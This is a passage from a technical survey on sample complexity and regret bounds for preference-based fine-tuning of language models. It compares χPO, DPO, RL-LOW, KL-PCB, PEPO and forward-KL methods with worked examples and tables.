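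Huang and colleagues prove a bound with the same three terms for χPO, a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. χPO replaces log(π/π0) in DPO with π/π0 + log(π/π0) and clips the resulting reward gaps. The added ratio makes the method pessimistic, and the logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which DPO's change of variables requires. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the candidate policies include the optimum of the penalised objective. The bound also includes the logarithm of the number of candidates and a factor exponential in the range of the rewards.

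The best penalty strength depends on C*, which developers don't know. If they set η at order √n without knowing C*, the regret bound is of order C*/√n instead of √(C*/n), which is ten times larger when C* is 100.

Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which χPO has regret of order 1/√n but DPO has regret of order 1/log n, even with the best possible η. If η is larger than about 2 log n, DPO can put almost all its probability on a poorly tested response. If η is smaller, the penalty keeps the policy too close to the reference. With a million comparisons, and ignoring constants, the regret is 0.001 for χPO and 0.07 for DPO. The rates differ because, for rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the χ² penalty can raise a response's probability only by a factor of order 1 + ηR, compared with exp(ηR) under a KL penalty.

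The experiments on summarising text fit this account, though they cover only a few settings. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty 1/η | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At their best settings, the two methods differ by less than the standard error. The benefit of χPO in these tests is that a weak penalty or extra epochs lower its performance much less.

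### Fine-tuning on good answers as pessimism

Developers often add a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss to reward the policy for giving the preferred responses a high probability. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) shows that this term can be a form of pessimism.

Their starting point is a contest between a policy and an adversary who picks the reward function. The adversary wants a reward that fits the comparisons well but makes the policy look bad relative to a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the data. For a policy π, the adversary minimises

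L(r) + κ · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π0) ),

where L(r) is the average logistic loss and κ sets how much the adversary cares about lowering π's reward. The learner chooses the policy that does best against this adversary. A response with an inflated score then gains little, because the adversary can lower its reward wherever the data don't rule that out.

Under certain conditions, the learner and the adversary can move in either order without changing the result. If the adversary moves first, the learner's best reply to r is the closed-form policy π_r, whose regularised value is (1/η) log Z(x). The term that κ multiplies becomes (1/η) log Z(x) − r(x,a), averaged over baseline responses a. By the closed form, this equals −(1/η) log[π_r(a|x)/π0(a|x)]. Since π0 is fixed, what remains is the DPO loss plus an imitation loss,

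(κ/η) · E_base[−log π(a|x)].

Liu and colleagues prove that the contest gives a regret of order 1/√n relative to any policy that the data cover well, when κ and 1/η are both of order 1/√n. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method, value-incentivised preference optimisation, that reaches the same rate for linear rewards.

In a small example from Liu and colleagues, responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison is one that a won against b. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy never gives b, regardless of how often it gives a or c, so the policy might give c half the time. Adding the imitation term makes it always give a. The term does not protect against an unlucky label, because b wins that comparison 38% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and the combined loss would then make the policy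 always give b.

The condition for changing the order of moves is roughly that the set of candidate rewards is convex, as it is for linear rewards. Huang and colleagues object that language models do not satisfy this condition. They prove that without convexity, DPO with the imitation term can lose its guarantee under single-policy coverage, and that it also fails in the example where plain DPO converges only at a rate of 1/log n. The case for using the term in language models is therefore mainly empirical. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the term greatly reduced DPO's tendency to lower the probability of preferred responses and improved results on standard chat benchmarks.

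### Exponentially small regret

All these bounds hold for the hardest problem of a given size. Chen and Tan (2026), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, instead fix one problem and ask how regret falls as its data grow. They assume linear rewards with a known bound, a finite number of prompts and a unique best response to each. Their algorithm, RL-LOW, has four steps:

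1. For every pair of responses that raters compared, compute the win rate and clip it to the range that the bound on rewards allows.
2. Convert each win rate to log-odds, which estimate the pair's reward gap.
3. For any two responses to a prompt, write their feature difference as a weighted sum of the feature differences of compared pairs. Among all such weights w, choose those with the smallest Σ w²/N, where N is each pair's share of the comparisons.
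4. Estimate the gap between the two responses by the same weighted sum of log-odds, and give the response that beats all others.

The minimum in step 3, γ, measures how noisy the estimated gap is. For small gaps, its variance is about 4γ/n. The hardness of the problem is

H = max γ/Δ²,

where the maximum runs over all prompts and all responses that are not the best, γ belongs to the comparison with the best response, and Δ is the true gap. A problem is hard if some rival is close to the best response, or if the data compare the two only rarely or indirectly.

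The expected regret of RL-LOW is at most exp(−n/(cH)) for large enough n, where c depends only on the bound on rewards. In the two-response example, γ = 1, H = 1/Δ², and c is about 8 for small gaps. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed to reach the same bound.

The earlier example with 100 items and 99,000 comparisons shows the effect of the design. Suppose one item leads all others by 0.5. If raters compare all pairs equally often, γ is 99 and H is about 400, so the chance that a given rival looks better is at most of order 10⁻¹⁴. If the items form a chain with the best one at an end, γ is 9,801 for the item at the other end and H is about 39,000, so the exponential bound is useless at this sample size.

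Chen and Tan also prove that the dependence on H is unavoidable. They take a problem and change the weights just enough to make the closest rival the best response. Any method that does well on one version must sometimes fail on the other, because the same data can arise from both with a probability of order exp(−n/H), up to a constant in the exponent. The lower bound applies to problems where one rival is clearly harder to rule out than the others. Its exponent has the same order as the upper bound's, but the constants differ.

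RL-LOW does not adapt the pessimistic MLE because that estimator's guarantee fails with probability δ. For expected regret to shrink exponentially, δ would have to shrink exponentially too, at a rate that depends on the unknown H. But RL-LOW is not pessimistic, and it needs every rival to be well covered. In the four-response example, only a fraction 1/n of the comparisons test the first feature, so H grows in proportion to n and the exponential bound never shrinks. RL-LOW would make the greedy policy's mistake 27% of the time.

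Kang obtains an exponential rate for ordinary reward fitting on comparisons drawn from the reference policy. Under his conditions, order log(1/ε) comparisons suffice for a regret of ε. His main assumption is that every reward function in the fitted class, on almost every prompt, scores its best response above all others by at least a fixed margin. Maximising any of these functions then gives either zero regret or at least some fixed amount, so the MLE only has to avoid clearly wrong functions.

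This is a much stronger assumption than a margin in the true reward. If two linear reward functions disagree about the best response, some reward function on the line between them has two responses tied for best. The usual linear class, in which the weights may lie anywhere in a ball, therefore violates the condition unless all its members agree on the best response. The result fits a finite list of quite different reward functions better than a reward model with adjustable weights.

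### Why the fast bounds do not contradict the worst case

A worst-case bound is set by the hardest problem at each n, and that problem can change as n grows. A bound like Chen and Tan's describes a single problem that stays fixed as n grows. The table shows both kinds of bound for the two-response example.

| Comparisons n | Regret when Δ = 0.1 | Largest regret for any gap | Gap at which it occurs |
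|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.0057 | 0.011 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000003 | 0.0034 | 0.015 |

With 100 comparisons, the regret at a gap of 0.1 almost matches the slow bound. With 10,000, the same gap is easy, and the worst case is a gap about a tenth as large. The hardest problem at each n has H proportional to n, so exp(−n/(cH)) stays constant. RL-LOW has both guarantees, because Chen and Tan prove that its regret is also of order 1/√n at every n, with a constant that depends on coverage but not on the gaps. This slightly improves on the pessimistic MLE, whose high-probability bound implies an expected regret of order √((log n)/n).

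The same distinction applies when new comparisons arrive during training. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves that total regret without a KL penalty grows at most as √T over T rounds in the worst case, and leaves bounds for individual problems to future work.

### When most preferences are clear

Real prompts probably include both near-ties and clear preferences. Luo and colleagues describe the mix with a margin condition, meant to capture "clear human beliefs". Under this condition, the share of prompts on which the best response beats a rival with probability less than 1/2 + t is at most of order t^(α/(1−α)), where α lies between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same limit applies to the share of prompts on which the best response leads by less than t reward points. At α = 1/2 the limit is proportional to t, and near-ties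 disappear as α approaches 1.

They prove that regret is at most of order E^(1/(3−2α)), where E is the mean squared reward error, summed over responses. Without the condition, their exponent is 1/3, which is weaker than the 1/2 that the three-part split already gives. A short argument also improves the bound with the condition. On prompts with a gap above t, a mistake requires an error above t, so these prompts contribute at most order E/t. On the rest, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives at most order √E · t^(α/(2−2α)). Choosing t to make these two bounds equal gives regret of at most order E^(1/(2−α)).

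| α | Share of prompts with a gap below t | Regret in the theorem, if E is of order 1/n | Regret in the sharper argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | n^(−0.33) | n^(−0.5) |
| 0.5 | order t | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.67) |
| 0.9 | order t⁹ | n^(−0.83) | n^(−0.91) |
| close to 1 | almost none | close to n^(−1) | close to n^(−1) |

Even with a strict margin, these bounds give a rate of 1/n instead of an exponential one, because they use only the average squared error. An average of 1/n still allows large errors on a fraction 1/n of prompts, and each of these errors could change the policy's choice. Chen and Tan's proof instead bounds the probability of a large error for each prompt separately.

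That extra information matters for near-ties too. Suppose each prompt has two responses and n comparisons of its own, and the gaps Δ are spread evenly between 0 and 2 points. Averaging Δ·Φ(−Δ√n/2) over the gaps gives a regret of about 1/(2n). The average regret falls at the fast rate even though some prompts are arbitrarily close to ties, because only a fraction of order 1/√n of the prompts have gaps small enough to cause mistakes, and each mistake loses only order 1/√n in reward.

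For neural reward models, the margin condition helps less because the reward error falls slowly. Luo and colleagues combine the condition with their bound on E from the previous section, n^(−s/(2s+d)). With s = 2 and d = 10, the regret falls as n^(−0.05) without the condition and at best as n^(−0.14) with it.

Clear preferences make the best response easier to find, even though they make the reward harder to estimate. With a gap of 6 points, the better response wins 99.75% of the time. The squared error in the estimated gap after n comparisons is about 400/n, a hundred times that for a near-tie, but the chance of picking the worse response falls below one in a billion after only ten comparisons.

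## Why can a KL penalty bring the rate to 1/n?

In the two-response example, the largest regret of a reward-maximising policy fell as 1/√n, while the regularised gap of a KL-penalised policy fell as 1/n on the same comparisons. The rates differ because the KL penalty adds curvature to the objective. Expected reward alone is linear in the policy's probabilities, so its maximum lies at a corner where the policy always gives one response, and a small reward error can move the policy to another corner. With the penalty, the objective has a single rounded peak, and a small shift in the policy near this peak lowers the objective only in proportion to the square of the shift.

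### The gap as a squared reward error

The closed form of the target policy led earlier to the identity

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/η)·KL(π̂‖π*), averaged over prompts.

The next step is to express this KL divergence through the reward error u(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − r*(x,a). The learned policy is proportional to π0·exp(ηr̂), which is the same as π*·exp(ηu). Consider the policies in between,

ρ_t(a|x) ∝ π*(a|x)·exp(tηu(x,a)), for t from 0 to 1.

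They start at the target policy and end at the learned one. For a single prompt, let K(t) = log Σₐ π*(a|x)·exp(tηu(x,a)). Its first derivative is η times the average of u under ρ_t, and its second derivative is η² times the variance of u under ρ_t. The definition of KL divergence gives KL(π̂‖π*) = K′(1) − K(1). Since K(0) = 0, integration by parts turns this into the integral of t·K″(t), and therefore

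J(π*) − J(π̂) = η ∫₀¹ t·Var_t(u) dt,

where Var_t(u) is the variance of the reward error over responses from ρ_t, averaged over prompts. The formula is exact. When u is small, every ρ_t is close to π*, and the gap is about (η/2)·Var(u) under the target policy. A squared reward error of order 1/n thus gives a gap of order η/n.

Lemma 3.9 of Zhao and colleagues is a slightly looser version of this formula, which bounds the gap by η times the mean squared reward error under one of the policies in between. They prove it with a Taylor expansion and the mean value theorem. The equality in the lemma omits a factor between 0 and 1 that the appendix keeps, but the inequality holds with or without it.

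The variance matters because comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding such a constant to r̂ changes the mean of u but not its variance, so the gap stays the same.

In the earlier example about South Africa, the right answer is 2 points better and the target policy gives it 65% of the time at η = 1. If the fitted reward difference is 2.2, the learned policy gives the right answer 69% of the time and the gap is 0.0044. If the fitted difference is 2.1, the reward error is half as large and the gap is 0.0011, about a quarter of what it was.

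### Where the older proof lost the fast rate

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* also studied the KL-regularised objective, but its bound falls only as 1/√n. As Zhao and colleagues reconstruct the argument, it begins with a split like the one used for regret:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*].

The argument then replaces each difference by its absolute value and uses coverage to bound the mean absolute reward error under the policies by a coverage coefficient C times the same error on the data. The error on the data is of order 1/√n, so the gap is of order C/√n, and order C²/ε² samples suffice for a gap of ε.

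With a fitted difference of 2.2, the first part is −0.130 and the second is +0.139, so they almost cancel and leave 0.0088, twice the true gap. In general, their sum is (1/η)·[KL(π̂‖π*) + KL(π*‖π̂)], which is also quadratic in the reward error, so the split alone does not worsen the rate. Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation and gives 0.27, about 60 times the gap, and this figure only halves when the reward error halves.

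### How few comparisons could suffice?

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for learning from comparisons. They construct M equally common prompts with two responses each. The better response has reward c, the other has reward 0, and the reference policy chooses each with probability 1/2. Either response can be the better one for each prompt, so there are 2^M possible reward functions, and log N, where N is the size of the reward class, is proportional to M.

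Each prompt receives about n/M comparisons. A comparison carries information of order c² about which response is better, so with fewer than order 1/c² comparisons per prompt, any learner favours the wrong response on a sizeable share of prompts. On each of these prompts the learner does no better than an even split, whose gap is

(1/η)·log cosh(ηc/2).

This is about ηc²/8 when ηc is small and about c/2 when ηc is large. Under a strong penalty, a loss of order ε therefore corresponds to c² of order ε/η, and the learner needs order η/ε comparisons per prompt to avoid it. Under a weak penalty, it corresponds to c of order ε, and the learner needs order 1/ε². Over all prompts, the number of comparisons must be at least of order

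min(η·log N/ε, log N/ε²).

The theorem applies when η > 4 and ε < 1/256. For η = 10 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 10,000·log N and the second is 1,000,000·log N, so the penalty permits a hundredfold reduction in sample size. The two terms are equal when ε = 1/η, so at η = 1,000 and the same ε there is no reduction.

Letting the learner choose which responses to compare would not help here, because each prompt has only one pair. Zhao and colleagues reach the η/ε order for small ε with two rounds of data collection, though their upper bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

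### Fixed datasets and the policies in between

With a fixed dataset, the difficulty is that the data come from π0, while the formula for the gap involves the reward error under ρ_t. Suppose no policy between the target and the learned one gives a response more than C times as often as π0. The variance under ρ_t is then at most C times the centred squared error on the data. Inserting the earlier bound on that error, 32e^(2D)·ln(N/δ)/n for reward gaps of at most D, gives

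J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 16·η·C·e^(2D)·ln(N/δ)/n.

This holds for comparisons and for plain maximum likelihood. The weakness is that C has to cover policies that depend on the errors in r̂. For rewards between 0 and 1, C can be as large as exp(η). *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has a bound of this kind, with a factor of η·exp(η).

Overestimated rewards cause nearly all of the gap. Suppose η = 10 and the reference policy gives response b once in a thousand times and response a otherwise. Both responses have the same true reward, so the target policy is the reference policy. If the fitted reward of b is 1 point too high, the learned policy gives b 96% of the time and the gap is 0.64. If it is 1 point too low, the learned policy almost never gives b and the gap is 0.0001, more than 6,000 times smaller.

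Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, exploit this asymmetry. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, assumes that each response in the data has a noisy numerical rating, and it has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function to the ratings by least squares.
2. Subtract β·D(x,a) from the fitted reward of each response, where β is of order √(log N/n).
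3. Insert the lowered reward into the closed form π0·exp(ηr̂)/Z.

D(x,a) measures how poorly the data determine the reward of response a to prompt x. D² is the largest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of their squared disagreement about this response to their average squared disagreement on the data. For linear rewards it is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where φ is the response's feature vector and Σ is now the average of φφᵀ over the data. If each prompt-response pair has its own separate reward, D² is one divided by that pair's frequency in the data.

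With high probability, the lowered reward is nowhere above the true one, so u ≤ 0 for every response. This removes the policies in between from the bound. As t grows, the mean of u² under ρ_t changes at a rate of η times the covariance of u² and u. When u is never positive, u² falls as u rises, so this covariance cannot be positive. The mean squared error is therefore largest at t = 0, under the target policy, and

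J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η·E_π*[u²].

The error in the lowered reward is at most twice the amount subtracted, so the gap is at most 4ηβ²·D*², where D*² is the average of D² over the target policy's responses. This bound is of order η·D*²·log N/n. The data need to cover only the target policy because the average is taken over that policy's responses.

They also show that, for some problems in which the target policy gives no response more than C times as often as the reference policy, every algorithm needs at least order

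min(η/ε, 1/ε²)·C·log N

samples. They conclude that covering the target policy alone is both sufficient and necessary for the fast rate. The upper and lower bounds use different measures of coverage, however, and neither measure limits the other in general. With linear rewards, for example, a response that the target policy gives often but the reference policy gives rarely has a large probability ratio, yet its D² can be small if other responses test the same features. When S prompts have A responses each, D*² can be as large as S·A·C. The conclusion is therefore right about which policy needs coverage, but it leaves open exactly how much.

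The maximum likelihood bound above shows that the 1/n rate doesn't require pessimism, but pessimism removes the exponential factor. In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) find the same pattern in tasks with several steps and numerical rewards. Their algorithm reaches order 1/ε without pessimism, but with a factor exponential in η and in the square of the number of steps. A pessimistic version keeps the rate and removes that factor.

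Zhao, Ji and colleagues also replace the KL penalty with stronger ones, such as the χ² penalty. A plain least-squares fit then reaches a gap of order η·log N/n with no coverage factor. These penalties keep both the target and learned policies close to the reference policy, so errors on rare responses hardly matter. The target policy changes along with the penalty, so this result is not simply an improvement on the KL one.

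Their simulations agree with the theory. On the two-response problems from the lower-bound proof, KL-PCB's gap fell roughly as 1/n, averaged over 100 runs. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the choice of reference policy mattered considerably under the KL penalty until the dataset was large, but under the χ² penalty it stopped mattering with much less data.

### From the fast rate to the slow one

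Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) settle the question almost completely for a finite set of prompts and responses in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. They too assume numerical ratings, with S prompts, A responses to each, true rewards between 0 and 1, and data from the reference policy. C is again the largest value of π*(a|x)/π0(a|x). Their version of KL-PCB averages each response's ratings and subtracts √(4·log(2SA/δ)/m), where m is the number of those ratings.

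The fast bound starts from η·E_π*[u²]. A response to a prompt with frequency p receives about n·p·π0(a|x) ratings, so its squared error is of order 1/(n·p·π0(a|x)). The target policy gives that response to that prompt with probability p·π*(a|x). Multiplying the two leaves at most C/n, and adding up all SA combinations gives a gap of order

ηSAC/n.

The slow bound ignores the curvature. Because the lowered reward is never too high, the gap is at most the average amount by which it underestimates the target policy's responses. Each term is then of order √(p·π*(a|x))·√(C/n), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum by order

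√(SAC/n).

Both bounds hold, so the smaller one applies. They are equal at η = √(n/(SAC)), where the typical reward error is about 1/η. With a smaller η, an error of this size changes the odds between two responses only moderately, and the quadratic approximation is good. With a larger η, the same error can reverse the policy's choice, much as it does for a policy that only maximises reward.

With one prompt, ten responses, C = 5 and 5,000 ratings, SAC/n = 0.01 and the change comes at η = 10. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

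| η | Fast term, n = 5,000 | Slow term, n = 5,000 | Smaller term, n = 5,000 | Smaller term, n = 20,000 | Smaller term, n = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Increasing the number of ratings from 5,000 to 20,000 divides the bound by four at η = 1 and η = 10, but only by two at η = 100. For any fixed η, the fast rate begins once n exceeds η²SAC, which is 500,000 ratings at η = 100.

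The figures show scaling and are not guarantees. With δ = 0.05, the proof of the fast bound has a factor of 128·log²(2SA/δ), which is about 4,600. The proven bound at η = 1 and n = 5,000 is therefore 46, far more than the range of the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. The value C = 5 is also only an upper limit at η = 1, because rewards in that range keep the ratio below e, or about 2.7.

Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds that match both terms up to logarithmic factors, once η and n are large enough relative to the other quantities. The earlier lower bounds lacked the factor A because they used only two responses per prompt. For a strong penalty, the new proof uses problems where the rewards of many responses are uncertain. The target policy gives each of these responses with some probability, so the learner has to estimate all their rewards, and the losses from separate mistakes add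 up.

When the penalty is weak, the proof uses ties between equally good responses. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over 30 responses, of which 10 are equally good and the other 20 slightly worse. A policy that maximises reward may always give the same one of the 10, which makes that response 30 times as likely as under the reference policy. The KL-regularised target still spreads its probability evenly over all 10 as the penalty vanishes, so its ratio is only 3. The problem is still hard even though C is small, and the factor A accounts for the remaining difficulty.

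### An ensemble of DPO policies

The lower bound of Zhao, Ye and colleagues is for comparisons, but the main theorems on KL-PCB and all the results of Ji and colleagues are for numerical ratings. Zhao, Ji and colleagues extend KL-PCB to Bradley–Terry comparisons, with an adapted version of D², and obtain a similar 1/ε rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound with both a fast and a slow term for comparisons too.

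PEPO makes DPO pessimistic without a separate reward model. It divides the comparisons into L disjoint parts and trains one policy on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss. For each response, it then takes the lowest probability among the L policies, after adjusting for the constant that comparisons do not determine. The final policy is proportional to these minimum values. Computing it exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, but one can sample from it by drawing a response from one member of the ensemble and accepting it with a probability that depends on how much the other members agree.

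A response that wins by luck in one part of the data is unlikely to win by luck in all the others. The chance that every member overrates the same response falls exponentially with L, so an ensemble of logarithmic size makes the estimate pessimistic everywhere with high probability. For X prompts, A responses to each and rewards between 0 and R, the gap is at most of order

min( √(C·e^R·XA²/n), η·C∞·e^R·XA²/n ),

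again without logarithms. C∞ is the largest ratio between the target policy and the policy that produced the data, and C is the average of that ratio over the target policy's responses. The bound depends on the coverage of the target policy alone, and the method does not need to know which policy produced the data. This is useful for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many language models, some of them proprietary.

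The bound is larger for pairwise comparisons than for numerical ratings. For one prompt, ten responses, both coverage coefficients equal to 5, R = 1 and 5,000 comparisons, the fast term is 0.27η, compared with 0.01η for numerical ratings. The bound therefore changes to the slow rate at η of about 1.9 instead of 10. Part of the difference comes from the factor e^R and the rest from A² in place of A. Barla and colleagues note that χPO has a better dependence on the number of responses, although it requires knowing the data policy. It is unclear whether χPO or DPO with an imitation term can also reach the fast rate.

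In experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates at each method's best epoch were 76% for PEPO, 71% for χPO and 70% for DPO with an imitation term. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they were 87%, 83% and 72%. These results support pessimism as a remedy for overoptimisation, but they don't test the 1/n rate, because the experiments did not measure how the gap shrinks with more data. The experiments also used much smaller ensembles than the theorem requires. At δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 27 policies even for one prompt with ten responses, but two or three worked well in practice. Larger ensembles sometimes did worse because each member had less data.

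### Forward-KL penalties

Some methods reverse the order of the two policies in the penalty and maximise

E[r(x,a)] − (1/η)·E[KL(π0‖π)].

This forward-KL penalty punishes a policy for abandoning responses that the reference policy gives. It is a different objective, not the forward KL between the target and the learned policy that serves as an error measure elsewhere. Its optimal policy is

π*(a|x) = π0(a|x) / ( η·(λ(x) − r*(x,a)) ),

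where λ(x) is larger than every reward for the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to one. In the South Africa example, the policy gives the right answer 65% of the time at η = 1, the same as under the usual penalty. At η = 3 it does so only 87% of the time, instead of 99%, because probabilities no longer grow exponentially with reward.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* proves the first 1/ε bounds for this objective, improving on the earlier 1/ε², again with numerical ratings and a pessimistic reward estimate. With S prompts and A responses to each, order ηC²SA/ε samples suffice, and the lower bound is of order ηSA/ε. The two bounds differ by a factor of C², so only the right power of C remains open.

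The proof for KL-PCB does not carry over to a forward-KL penalty. It depends on the squared error being largest under the target policy, which pessimism guarantees for the usual penalty. With forward KL, the corresponding derivative depends on the skewness of the reward error, which can be positive or negative even when every error is negative. A general curvature argument also fails, because the curvature of this penalty can be as small as the smallest probability in the reference policy.

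The new proof returns to the split that the older analysis used, but keeps the cancellation. For a single prompt, let g = r* − r̂ ≥ 0 be the underestimate and y = 1 − π̂/π* the relative drop in a response's probability. The split bounds the gap by Σₐ π*·g·y. The gap also has an exact form, (1/η)·Σₐ π0·[−y − log(1 − y)]. Combining the two through a standard inequality for convex functions eliminates y and leaves

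gap ≤ 2η·Σₐ (π*²/π0)·g².

This is quadratic in the reward error, as before, but it has an additional factor π*/π0, which explains the C² in the upper bound.

Weakening the penalty brings back the slow rate here too. For two responses, the lower bound on the gap is of order min(η/n, 1/√n), and the same algorithm has an upper bound of order 1/√n that does not depend on η. For larger problems, the exact value of η at which the rate changes is still unknown.

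### Closeness to which optimum?

One objection is that all these fast rates measure distance from a regularised optimum rather than true reward. Zhao, Ji and colleagues stress that their gap depends on η and note that any guarantee for plain expected reward needs at least order 1/ε² samples.

The connection between the two measures is simple. Suppose the reference policy gives the best response with probability p. A policy that always gave the best response would pay a penalty of (1/η)·log(1/p), and the target policy does at least as well on the regularised objective. It follows that

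regret of π̂ ≤ regularised gap + (1/η)·log(1/p).

More data shrinks only the first term. To bring the second below ε, the developer has to raise η to at least log(1/p)/ε. The fast rate's η/ε samples then become log(1/p)/ε², which is the slow rate again. For example, if p is 1 in 100, keeping each term to at most 0.05 takes η = 92 and about 1,800 samples, ignoring coverage and constants. Reducing both terms to 0.005 takes η = 920 and about 184,000 samples, a hundred times as many.

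The same gap also corresponds to a larger KL divergence from the target when the penalty is weaker, because KL(π̂‖π*) is η times the gap. For n = 5,000, the bounds in the table allow a KL divergence of 0.01 at η = 1, 1 at η = 10, and 10 at η = 100. Under a weak penalty, the learned policy can lose little on the objective and still behave very differently from the target.

The usual reply is that developers want the regularised policy because the penalty preserves abilities the model acquired before preference training. Barla and colleagues describe the penalty's strength as a measure of how much preserving those abilities matters. Zhao, Ye and colleagues add that theories of pure reward maximisation depart from practice because they leave out the penalty. On this view, developers deliberately give up some reward by targeting the regularised policy, and that loss should not count as statistical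 error.

The reply is convincing when the developer sets η for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. It is less convincing when the penalty mainly guards against errors in the reward model, because more comparisons reduce those errors and make a weaker penalty safe. If the developer then weakens the penalty by raising η in proportion to √n, the fast bound, ηSAC/n, falls only as 1/√n.

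## When does a trained model approach a target language model at rate 1/n?

The fast rates under a KL penalty all concern a target that the developer builds from the reference policy and the true reward. *Beyond RLHF* starts instead from an ideal language model π* that exists independently of any training method and that raters reveal through their choices. A rater prefers a to b with probability

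P*(a ≻ b | x) = π*(a|x)^γ / (π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ).

The developer must then recover a distribution from n noisy clues about it. The paper proposes three methods and proves that, for each, the KL divergence between the learned policy and π* falls as 1/n.

### What raters reveal about π*

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by π*(b|x)^γ turns the formula into

P*(a ≻ b | x) = σ( γ log[π*(a|x)/π*(b|x)] ),

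which is the Bradley–Terry model with γ log π*(a|x) as the reward. Suppose π* answers "Ramaphosa" four times as often as "Zuma". Raters then prefer "Ramaphosa" 80% of the time at γ = 1, 94% at γ = 2 and 67% at γ = 0.5.

As a claim about raters, this adds nothing to the Bradley–Terry model, because every reward function r* fits the formula with π*(a|x) ∝ exp(r*(x,a)/γ). Comparisons also don't determine γ. If raters prefer "Ramaphosa" 80% of the time, the target's odds may be 4 to 1 with γ = 1, 2 to 1 with γ = 2, or 16 to 1 with γ = 0.5. The developer has to choose γ, and the theorems describe convergence to the resulting π*.

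The assumption defines the goal as a model that gives each response with probability proportional to exp(r*/γ), regardless of the reference policy. This is the KL-regularised target of the previous section with a uniform reference policy and η = 1/γ.

Other papers also treat preference training as learning a distribution. *A Density Estimation Perspective on Learning from Pairwise Human Preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a family of models of how annotators choose, fitting a reward amounts to modelling the annotator's implicit preference distribution. If annotators choose in some other way, the resulting policy can be badly tuned. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF implicitly imitates the distribution of the preference data.

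*Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that the only evaluation grounded in the preference data is win rate, or how often raters prefer one model's responses to another's. Against a fixed opponent, a policy gets its highest win rate by always giving the response most likely to beat that opponent. A perfect copy of π* would usually have a lower win rate, so if win rate is the goal, a model that approaches π* at rate 1/n is approaching the wrong policy.

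### Three estimators

Preference maximum likelihood fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Its loss for one comparison is

−log σ( γ log[π(a⁺|x)/π(a⁻|x)] ),

to which the developer may add a penalty (1/η)·KL(π‖π0). The first part is the DPO loss with the reference policy removed and γ in place of 1/η.

Preference distillation first fits a reward model r̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. The reward model then supplies a soft label for each pair, p̂ = σ(r̂(x,a⁺) − r̂(x,a⁻)), and the policy learns to reproduce it. If p_π is the preference probability that the policy implies, σ(γ log[π(a⁺|x)/π(a⁻|x)]), the loss is

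−p̂ log p_π − (1 − p̂) log(1 − p_π).

The reverse-KL method starts from the definition

KL(π‖π*) = −E_π[log π*(a|x)] − H(π),

where H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|x) log π(a|x) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its responses. The developer does not know log π*, but r̂/γ estimates it up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this estimate and multiplying by −γ gives an objective to maximise:

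E_π[r̂(x,a)] + γH(π) − (1/η)·KL(π‖π0).

The final entropy term is again optional. Without it, this is the ordinary RLHF objective, and developers can optimise it with the same reinforcement learning algorithms.

The convergence theorems drop the KL penalty from all three methods and rest on three assumptions:

1. The set Π of candidate policies is finite and contains π*. For distillation and reverse KL, the set of candidate rewards must also include one that corresponds to π*, and Π must contain the policy proportional to exp(r/γ) for every candidate reward r.
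2. Every candidate has a bounded centred reward. Take γ log π(a|x) and subtract its average over responses from the sampling policy μ. The result must lie between −γR and γR for every prompt and response.
3. The data cover the target's responses. For every candidate policy, the mean squared error in the centred reward under π* is at most C_Π times the same error under μ.

Let C_R be the coverage coefficient for the smaller set of policies that come from candidate rewards, and let N be the number of those rewards. Theorems 4 and 6 state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, preference maximum likelihood and distillation both have a forward KL, KL(π*‖π̂), of order

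C_Π · ln(|Π|/δ) / (γ²n).
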